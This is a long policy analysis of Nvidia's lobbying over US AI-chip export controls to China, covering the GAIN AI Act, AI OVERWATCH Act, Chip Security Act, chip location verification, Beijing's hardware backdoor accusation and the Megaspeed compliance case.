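When supply is tight, Nvidia still sells all 100,000 chips, so it loses little revenue in that quarter, but it can no longer freely choose its customers. It could not reserve chips for Chinese buyers to keep them from switching to Huawei, and its largest American customers would gain a legal claim on its output. Some of those customers also design their own AI chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that two of them, Microsoft and Amazon, backed the bill. Their support is weak evidence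 that the bill served the national interest, because both companies would have moved ahead of Chinese competitors in the queue for chips.

Nvidia said in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. If so, the bill would have added little beyond paperwork and delay. By mid-2026, however, Nvidia was reporting supply constraints, and the bill would have restricted its Chinese sales most when supply was short. Huang agreed with the bill's aim, telling reporters in December 2025 that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but he criticised the plan to require it by law, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*.

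The White House sided with Nvidia, and negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill. Fortune reported that Huang met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee in Washington on 3 December 2025, the day the news broke. He used the meeting with Trump to argue against the bill and against state AI laws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. These meetings probably came too late to decide the outcome, since Bloomberg Law reported the omission around midday. Nvidia's earlier lobbying may well have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the administration's own opposition. Trump announced five days later that he would allow H200 sales to China, and the bill would have restricted his freedom to do so.

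Part of the idea behind the GAIN AI Act survived in the condition on American shortages that BIS attached to H200 licences in January 2026. BIS can relax that condition whenever it chooses, without the approval from Congress that relaxing the Act would have required.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The administration's agreements with Nvidia gave Congress a new reason to intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for commercial concessions or government revenue. Washington had previously refused to negotiate with Beijing on such terms. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 to give Congress a say over chip sales, and his committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026. In July 2026 Banks got his version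 included in the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the act's main provisions as of early December. For at least 18 months, the act would forbid chipmakers to sell China and certain other countries anything as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The act also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.

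The 18-month bar would cost Nvidia no sales at first, because its B200, a Blackwell chip, already exceeds BIS's limits for case-by-case review. But the administration could raise those limits at any time, and Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow China a weakened Blackwell. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026 and the period begins then, the bar would rule out such a sale until about the middle of 2028. By then Nvidia will have moved on to later generations, and a Blackwell chip may look as dated as the H200 does now.

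The 30-day review would probably have less effect than it appears to. Congress can normally overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has long had a similar power over arms exports and has never used it to stop a sale the president wanted. In 2019 Trump vetoed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Still, Congress would learn of pending licences before any chips left the country, and a month of criticism could persuade an administration or a company to drop a sale.

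Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, published on 30 September, that the two companies lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. The same approach had worked a year earlier. Huang also dined privately with Republican senators in 2026 after declining to testify at a public hearing on AI, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (17 November 2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged lawmakers to leave chip controls out of the defence bill for the sake of the American chip industry.

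This time Nvidia's lobbying failed. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). House and Senate leaders then agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act, along with the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking chips after export, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. They still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Faisal reports that Scott gave it on 3 December 2026, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang.

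In his opening statement, Scott said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had met privately with the committee's Republicans a year earlier. At the public hearing, senators from both parties questioned him about chip smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company.

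As of 4 December, the chip provisions were not law. Congressional leaders were expected to release the common text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president would have to sign it. A veto was possible but would be a risky way to protect Nvidia, because it would also hold up the rest of the defence bill. Trump vetoed an NDAA in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

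### What Nvidia has spent

Nvidia's quarterly lobbying reports, which federal law requires, show a steep rise in spending from a low base. In the first quarter of 2024, Nvidia paid two outside firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Congress.wiki lists payments at the same rate to one outside firm, The Nickles Group, totaling $320,000 over four filings. Two firms at that rate would cost $640,000 a year. Nvidia reported spending nearly eight times as much in 2025, $4.97 million, according to *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026).

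Nvidia spent close to $1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and, according to Legis1, $1.9 million in the third. That leaves about $2.1 million of the year's total for the second and fourth quarters combined.

The timing suggests that Nvidia's lobbying spending rose for reasons besides China. Spending had already jumped in the first quarter, before the government required licences for the H20 in April and the dispute over the GAIN AI Act began. In January 2025, the departing Biden administration had issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, and Nvidia had far more revenue at stake under that rule than in China alone. The third-quarter peak fits the China dispute better, because it coincided with Nvidia's negotiations over H20 licences and the start of its public campaign against Banks's bill.

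Nvidia's lobbying spending is not unusual for a large technology company. The table compares it with spending by Meta, which owns Facebook, and by the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. All periods are calendar quarters or years.

| Period | Company | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | Nvidia | $0.16m, to two outside firms |
| First quarter of 2025 | Nvidia | Close to $1m |
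| Third quarter of 2025 | Nvidia | $1.9m |
| Full year 2025 | Nvidia | $4.97m |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI together | $3.17m |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together | About $7.5m |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Meta | $5.9m |

*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives the figure for the second quarter of 2026 and reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. Anthropic has supported tighter chip controls, so not all of this spending supported Nvidia's position. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, gives the combined figure for the third quarter, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's. Meta alone spent more than three-quarters as much as the other three companies combined.

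These sources are not fully consistent. POGO reports that the three companies' combined spending rose 22% from the second quarter to the third, which implies about $6.1 million in the second. Subtracting Anthropic and OpenAI's $3.17 million leaves roughly $3 million for Nvidia. Anthropic could have spent more than that only if OpenAI spent almost nothing. The discrepancy may arise because the sources count payments to outside lobbying firms differently. A company with its own lobbyists includes these payments in its total, and the outside firms report them as income, so adding the two counts the money twice.

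The reports also do not show how much Nvidia spent on any one bill, because a company names the bills and issues it lobbied on but does not have to divide its spending among them. Legis1 links Nvidia's activity in late 2025 to antitrust, the energy demands of data centres and the governance of AI, as well as to export controls. Nvidia therefore spent less than the full $4.97 million on its own reported lobbying against the GAIN AI Act that year.

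By the previous section's estimate, Nvidia could expect to gain at least $240 million a year from a one-percentage-point rise in its chance of regaining the Chinese market. Even the upper bound on its lobbying spending is small by comparison, so the amount a company spends on lobbying is a poor measure of how much it cares about the outcome.

### The CBS News estimate of $10.5 million

A much larger figure emerged just before the December hearing, when *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, by Isabel Vincent and Josh Boswell (CBS News, 1 December 2026), described a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to protect the industry's ability to sell technology to China. The article said Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run the effort. Teter also sits on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main American trade group for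 chip companies, and helped direct its lobbying.

Nvidia's own filings support slightly less than half of the total. *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a short article based on the CBS report, says the SIA spent another $1.8 million in 2025, including $250,000 on outside firms. Pritchard could not trace the remaining $3.7 million in the filings.

| Part of the CBS total | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
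| Nvidia's reported lobbying in 2025 | $4.97m | 47% |
| SIA's reported lobbying in 2025 | $1.8m | 17% |
| Not traced | About $3.7m | 36% |
| Total | Nearly $10.5m | 100% |

The remaining $3.7 million could be payments to Nvidia's outside firms, in which case the total counts them twice. At The Nickles Group's rate, that amount would pay for nearly twelve firms for a year, which is possible for a company with a large lobbying operation. It could also be spending from 2026 or by other organisations. Until it is accounted for, the filings support a total of at most $6.8 million, which includes Nvidia's and the SIA's lobbying on all subjects.

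The SIA spent its $1.8 million on behalf of many companies, lobbying on research funding and supply chains as well as exports, so that sum should also not be treated as Nvidia's money. According to Turner, a former SIA official said that Teter had co-opted the group to oppose stricter controls on sales to China. Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the SIA "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls". These accounts are evidence of Nvidia's influence within the SIA, but other members had Chinese customers too and may have wanted the same policy.

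CBS also reported that Nvidia had 4 lobbyists in 2022 and 34 by the time of its report. Three people with knowledge of the communications of Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told the network that he spoke several times a day with senior officials. These included the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department contains BIS and licenses Nvidia's exports. The SIA honoured Lutnick at an event in March. Lobbying reports don't assign a dollar value to such conversations. If the three sources are right, this contact may have mattered more than anything Nvidia paid a lobbying firm to do.

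### Whether chip sales slow China down

Nvidia presents its case as a matter of national interest. Huang spoke about American leadership in AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, the day he met Trump in December 2025, according to CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). Over the past two years, he has mainly argued that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei will take the sales and spend the revenue on better chips, and that much of the world's AI will continue to run on American technology as long as Chinese developers write software for Nvidia's hardware.

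Supporters of controls reply that computing power is the main thing Chinese AI developers lack. China has skilled researchers, ample electricity and willing investors, but it can't make enough advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. On this view, Nvidia's sales to China mostly add to Chinese companies' computing power and take few sales from Huawei.

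Much of the disagreement is about whether Chinese chipmakers can meet domestic demand. Let *D* be the computing power that Chinese companies want to buy in a year, *H* the amount that domestic chipmakers can supply, and *N* the amount that Nvidia offers. If buyers prefer Nvidia's chips and everyone can buy freely, then:

**Computing power bought = the smaller of D and (H + N)**

Suppose demand *D* is 100 and Nvidia's supply *N* is 20. If domestic supply *H* is 30, Nvidia's entry raises total sales from 30 to 50, and domestic chipmakers still sell everything they make. If *H* is 90, total sales rise only from 90 to 100, and domestic chipmakers lose 10 in sales. Nvidia's claim that its sales hold Huawei back therefore holds only if domestic supply is close to demand. As long as domestic supply is far below demand, Nvidia's sales mainly give China more computing power.

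Published estimates put the supply of Chinese-made AI chips well below China's demand. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei hoped to produce up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that make up a chip, for its Ascend AI processors in 2026. Huawei's leading model, the 910C, contains two dies and has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 12,500. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million Nvidia H200s for 2026.

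The table below converts these figures into total processing performance. It counts all of Huawei's output as 910Cs, which overstates the 2025 total because some of the chips were older and weaker.

| Quantity | Chips | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2025, by BIS's upper estimate | 200,000 | 2.5 billion |
| Huawei's target for 2026, as 910Cs | 800,000 | 10 billion |
| H200s reportedly ordered for 2026 | 2,000,000 | 31.6 billion |
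| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | 600,000 | 9.5 billion |

The reported H200 orders had about three times the computing power of Huawei's entire target for 2026. The real gap may be smaller, because buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need and Huawei is not the only Chinese chipmaker. Huawei's actual output could also have been above or below its target. But modest errors would not close so wide a gap, and smuggling also suggests that Chinese supply falls short. Huang told the Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). People would have little reason to smuggle these machines if Chinese suppliers could provide enough of comparable quality.

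Nvidia's argument is more plausible over a longer period, because China's domestic chip supply depends partly on past sales. Guaranteed customers give Huawei money to invest and experience in fixing faults. Beijing evidently believes something like this, since it has kept most H200s out while Chinese companies were short of computing power. Software may follow a similar pattern. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while using Huawei's to run the model. A month later DeepSeek released a model that worked on Huawei's hardware at launch. Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia, but the shortage of its chips was giving them a reason to make Huawei's work.

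Beijing's import policy also weakens Nvidia's argument. The formula assumes that Chinese companies can buy freely, but Beijing has admitted only small batches of H200s. Such limited sales can add computing power where China most needs it while taking very little business from Huawei. The available evidence therefore favors restricting sales for the next few years. Nvidia's case would be stronger if Huawei's output approached domestic demand and Beijing still let Chinese companies buy American chips, but Beijing's conduct so far makes that combination unlikely.

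### Huang's change of position

At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill, the GAIN AI Act, and pressure him to abandon it. He then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal. Banks's numbers match Nvidia's total lobbying budget for 2025 and the 34 lobbyists in the CBS report, although much of that money went to lobbying on other subjects. It is unclear from Huang's reply how far he had come to support the legislation, but Nvidia had at least moved away from its open opposition of 2025.

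Lost revenue is one explanation. Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments by mid-November, so new limits on sales to China would cost it less than before. But current sales alone do not explain its positions, because Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act in the autumn of 2025, when its licensed H20 sales were only about $50 million a quarter. Expected sales explain them better. In late 2025 Nvidia could hope for large H200 orders and was days away from getting permission to fill them. A year later it had that permission, but Beijing was refusing most of the chips.

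Political pressure increased in the same few weeks, so the two causes are hard to separate. Between the reports of lobbying at the end of September and the hearing in December, Huang resigned and returned, BIS tightened its rules, and committees in both chambers began questioning Nvidia's executives. House investigators interviewed Huang for more than 11 hours two days before the hearing. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump continued to support Huang and called him twice while Huang was out of office, but senators from both parties were openly hostile. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, wanted to subpoena members of Nvidia's board. Scott had also just agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act to the defence bill, so Huang had little to gain by attacking it.

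Nvidia's other concessions suggest that pressure had an effect of its own. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported that the company expanded its export-control programme on 30 November. Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (young companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia was still selling freely in these customers' markets, and the requirement could drive some of them away. The loss of Chinese sales gave Nvidia no reason to take that risk, but a congressional investigation into diversion did. Most likely, political pressure prompted the change, and poor prospects in China meant that Nvidia had little to lose by making it.

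Nvidia's next lobbying report, due on 20 January 2027, will cover the final negotiations over the defence bill. It should name the AI OVERWATCH Act if Nvidia's lobbyists worked on it, but companies do not have to disclose whether they lobbied for or against a bill.

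## Location tracking in chips and China's backdoor accusation

The Chip Security Act, one of the three measures that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill, would require a way to check where American AI chips are after export. Its sponsors want to stop smuggling, but Beijing treated the idea as a threat. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, so Nvidia had to assure Chinese customers that nobody could track or control its chips while American lawmakers were asking it to make tracking possible.

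### How location verification works

Location verification is any technical means of confirming where a chip is after its sale. Satellite navigation is unsuitable because its signals are weak inside data centres and cheap equipment can imitate them. A more promising method measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a server at a known location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains the method and its limits.

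The server first has to identify the chip. During production, the manufacturer stores a different secret key in each chip and records the matching public key. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. Because the number changes every time, an old answer can't be reused. A valid signature shows that someone has access to that chip's key, but not where the chip is.

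Timing the answer does. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. Half of the round trip gives the approximate one-way delay, which limits how far away the chip can be:

**Greatest possible distance (km) = one-way delay (ms) × 200**

IAPS applied this formula to a server in Osaka, using measured internet delays from two other cities.

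| Chip's actual location | One-way delay to Osaka | Greatest possible distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | About 400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | About 1,360 km |

The chip in Tokyo must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka. The nearest point in China is roughly 950 kilometres away, so the server can narrowly rule out China. The chip in Shanghai could be anywhere within 4,848 kilometres, an area that includes Tokyo as well as most of China. A regulator would have to investigate further, because that result leaves China possible without proving that the chip is there.

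Both delays are longer than the distances require, because internet traffic takes indirect routes and passes through equipment that slows it down. A smuggler can easily add more delay, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Tokyo, the smuggler would have to speed up the reply. Even a perfectly straight fibre from Shanghai to Osaka would take 6.8 milliseconds, longer than the reply from Tokyo. Governments and other well-equipped adversaries might use faster links or tamper with the servers, so IAPS expects the method to work better against ordinary smugglers.

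Accuracy depends largely on how close the servers are to the chip. A later design document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites experiments with a median error of less than 100 kilometres. This is usually enough to identify a chip's country, but not near a border, and the document recommends extra servers around Taiwan and South Korea. It also points out a weakness in the identity check. Most GPUs cannot run the exchange themselves and rely on the host computer's CPU. If someone copied a GPU's key to another machine, the timing would give that machine's location instead.

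Inventory software, a simpler approach, runs on a data centre's own computers, lists the chips connected to them and reports their condition. Combined with signed identities, it can show that a company still has working access to the chips it bought. But unless something outside the data centre also times the replies, the reported location depends on information from the operator, who may be under suspicion. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rates timed replies backed by physical inspections above inventory tools. It also warns that significant shortcomings in location verification have received too little attention.

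A chip can report its location only when it is switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that timed replies offer little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would send no replies. US authorities have covered part of this gap by hiding tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Location also does not reveal who is using a chip.

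### What the Chip Security Act would require

When Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to make location verification compulsory for exported AI chips. The House has since loosened this considerably. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text from that July, accepts several mechanisms:

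- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic certifications by an American company that it still controls the chips
- timed replies to trusted servers
- other methods that the Commerce Department approves

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Under the main provisions, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have one year from the act becoming law to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose audits as the mechanism, so the act might not lead to any tracking in the chips themselves.

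The department would also have a year to write a rule requiring companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden place, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. In the Osaka example, the slow reply from Shanghai would eventually lead to a report, even though it proves nothing by itself. The rule would make the method much more useful, because a smuggler who disconnects a chip also causes the check to fail, which would lead to a report too.

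Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, but the stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment or bring back missing chips beforehand. These criticisms of the House text are reasonable, but the final version in the defence bill, still unpublished on 4 December 2026, may differ.

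The House text also leaves open who should check where chips are. CSET recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. A chip company that ran the servers would have a conflict of interest because it would be looking for violations by its own customers.

### Beijing's accusation

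The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the company said it expected to resume H20 sales. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and to submit documents. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a device's security. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either function.

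Nvidia denied the accusation. In a post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs did not and should not have backdoors or kill switches (controls that let an outsider disable a chip remotely). He argued that hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit any such weakness. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and planned to keep spare keys for.

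Reber's post did not settle the argument over tracking. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that checking a chip's location by timing its replies requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the Chip Security Act did not call for either. A company can therefore reject both and still support location checks. Nvidia's public position blurred this distinction, which suited its effort to reassure Chinese customers.

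The regulator also blurred this distinction, but its concern had some basis. IAPS suggests that governments could eventually pair location checks with "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip outside its permitted area. The House bill would let the Commerce Department add stronger mechanisms later, so a Chinese buyer could not be sure that the feature would remain limited to location. Beijing also had an industrial motive, since doubts about Nvidia's security help Huawei. Its objections to American controls go well beyond backdoors. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the Chip Security Act and the two other chip bills as a danger to global supply chains.

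### Why Nvidia resisted, and why some engineers object

The direct cost of location checks is too small to explain Nvidia's reluctance. IAPS's 2024 study put the cost of setting up a basic system and running it for several years at less than $1 million. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Nvidia's Hopper sales to China in early 2025 came to roughly $50 million a day, so even the highest annual estimate equals about six hours of those sales.

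Losing customers would cost Nvidia far more, and Transformer concludes that the company feared a loss of trust abroad that could threaten its market share. Location tracking would be especially damaging in China, where the government was already urging companies to buy domestic chips and could cite American tracking as a reason to do so. Customers elsewhere might also hesitate if they thought Washington could monitor their data centres. Nvidia also denied that there was a problem to solve. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but in December 2026 he told senators he believed smuggling was taking place.

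The industry's public objections were mainly technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different response from Nvidia's engineers in technical discussions. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. His account is uncorroborated, and he had an interest in the bill's success, but it is plausible because Nvidia was already offering a tool that used some of the same technology.

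Some objections have nothing to do with chip sales. In 2015 fifteen prominent cryptographers and security engineers, including Ronald Rivest and Bruce Schneier, argued in *Keys Under Doormats* that building government access into secure systems makes them more complex and gives attackers a valuable target. Their reasoning about encrypted communications also applies directly to kill switches. Someone who stole the controls could shut down thousands of chips at once, perhaps in hospitals or power companies.

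The backdoor accusation applies less strongly to location checks that time a chip's replies to a server, because they give the server no access to the chip's data. But data centres would still have to let outside servers through their firewalls, and any mistake in the new software could give attackers a way in.

Unreliable measurements are another problem. IAPS found that a signal took about 356 milliseconds to travel from Seoul to Shanghai and back, slightly longer than from Seoul to Bratislava and back, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. By the formula above, a chip with the Shanghai delay could be up to 35,600 kilometres away. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the measurement cannot rule out any location. An honest customer could fail the check because of a similarly bad connection. Operators can reduce false alarms by repeating the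 test over several days and adding servers nearby, but they would still need people to investigate the remaining cases.

*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location reveals little unless its user is also known. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The second objection is stronger, because regulators don't need to follow every chip in real time to catch smugglers, but even perfect tracking would miss Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

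### Nvidia makes its tool compulsory

Nvidia made its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November 2026. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The company announced new compliance posts at the same time. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

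Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence in May 2026 as a free management tool for viewing a company's GPUs around the world, monitoring their health and checking their integrity with cryptography (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also uses data from the servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are in authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). If so, it combines inventory software with some form of timed reply. How much protection this offers depends on details Nvidia has not explained, such as where the servers are and whether a customer could interfere with the results.

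Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists other gaps in the announcement. Nvidia did not give a starting date, name the chips covered or say what would happen to a company that refused. It also left unclear whether BIS would receive data outside audits. Citing Tech Times, Voltgrid reports that the signed identity check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. That would exclude the H100 and H200, although Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location verification on H100s. The same article, citing CSET, says timed replies are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best.

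100,000 GPUs is also a small number for a company of Nvidia's size. At an assumed $50,000 per GPU, including the networking equipment sold with it, Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 would represent more than two million GPUs. The new requirement will raise coverage, but it applies only to neoclouds abroad. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers often buy through a distributor or shell company in a third country, which then relabels the chips and disappears. Such a buyer might never install the software. The tool is more likely to catch a genuine cloud company that moves or resells some of its chips, if someone follows up when those chips stop reporting.

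Besides the political pressure on Nvidia, its commercial incentives had changed, because tracking might now protect its sales in Southeast Asia. In 2025 tracking mainly threatened sales to China, but by late November 2026 the licensed shipments there had stopped. BIS's new rule also gave buyers in Southeast Asia a reason to accept tracking, since a company that can show where its chips are may find it easier to get the licences the rule requires. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped win approval.

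### Locating chips under an AI agreement

Governments might agree to limit how much computing power a developer can use to train an AI model. To enforce such a limit, they would need to know where large numbers of chips are. Avellar argues that export controls offer a chance to test methods for locating chips before an agreement exists.

A limit of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre would equal about 100,000 H200 chips, because each performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report computing clusters at that level. Timed replies could confirm that a country's declared chips were in roughly the right place. But with an error of 32 kilometres, they could not distinguish one data centre of 150,000 chips, which would exceed the limit, from two neighbouring ones of 75,000, so inspectors would have to visit.

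Undeclared chips are a harder problem because they would not respond. Inspectors could only infer their existence by comparing responses with production records. If a manufacturer had sold a million chips and 950,000 responded from declared sites, the other 50,000 might be broken, in storage or in a secret data centre. This comparison requires a record of every chip sold. The House version of the Chip Security Act allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to keep such a record for exported chips. Rehman criticises the lack of a requirement, partly because the records could help verify a treaty.

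The two sides would also have to trust whoever runs the servers and holds the keys. China is unlikely to accept Nvidia or BIS in that role, and the United States would want equivalent checks on Huawei's chips. The United States can make tracking a condition of buying American hardware, but it would need China's consent to track chips made there.

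## Megaspeed and Nvidia's export compliance

Few exported chips can transmit their location, so the US government relies largely on companies to notice when a buyer may be sending chips to China. The most closely examined case is Nvidia's handling of its customer Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips. As of early December 2026, neither government had charged the company or published proof that its chips reached China.

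### What a seller has to check

A chip company's "know your customer" duty comes mainly from the Export Administration Regulations, BIS's export control rules. They forbid a company to sell or ship a controlled product if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. US law does not require the company to investigate every buyer.

Under BIS guidance attached to the regulations, a seller can normally accept what a customer tells it about who will use a product and where. If the seller sees a "red flag", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business, it must ask questions. If the answers do not resolve the doubt, it should hold back the sale or take the facts to BIS. The guidance also warns against "self-blinding", for example by discouraging customers from volunteering awkward information. BIS can attribute one employee's knowledge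 to the whole company, so keeping bad news from executives does not protect the firm.

In May 2025 BIS published red flags specific to AI chips, including a data centre that cannot show it has the power, cooling or space to run the servers it is buying. BIS also advised sellers to check when a new customer was founded and who ultimately owns it.

Ownership matters because, until November 2026, companies could generally send advanced AI chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Sales to Megaspeed could therefore have broken the law if Megaspeed sent the chips on to China or if it had a Chinese parent. With a Chinese parent, every sale would have needed a licence, even if the chips never left Malaysia. Renting the chips to Chinese companies over the internet was generally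 legal at the time.

BIS can fine a company for exporting without a required licence even if the company made an honest mistake, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully. Convicted individuals can face up to 20 years in prison.

### Megaspeed's growth and purchases

Megaspeed split in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of an October 2025 New York Times investigation. It had no revenue that year and more than $294 million in 2024. Over the same period, its total assets grew about 90-fold to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records reported in Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

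Fast growth is a reason to ask questions, but weak evidence of smuggling. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, grew its revenue from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024. Megaspeed's revenue of $294 million also fits a genuine rental business. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, renting out about 13,400 GPUs all year would bring in that much.

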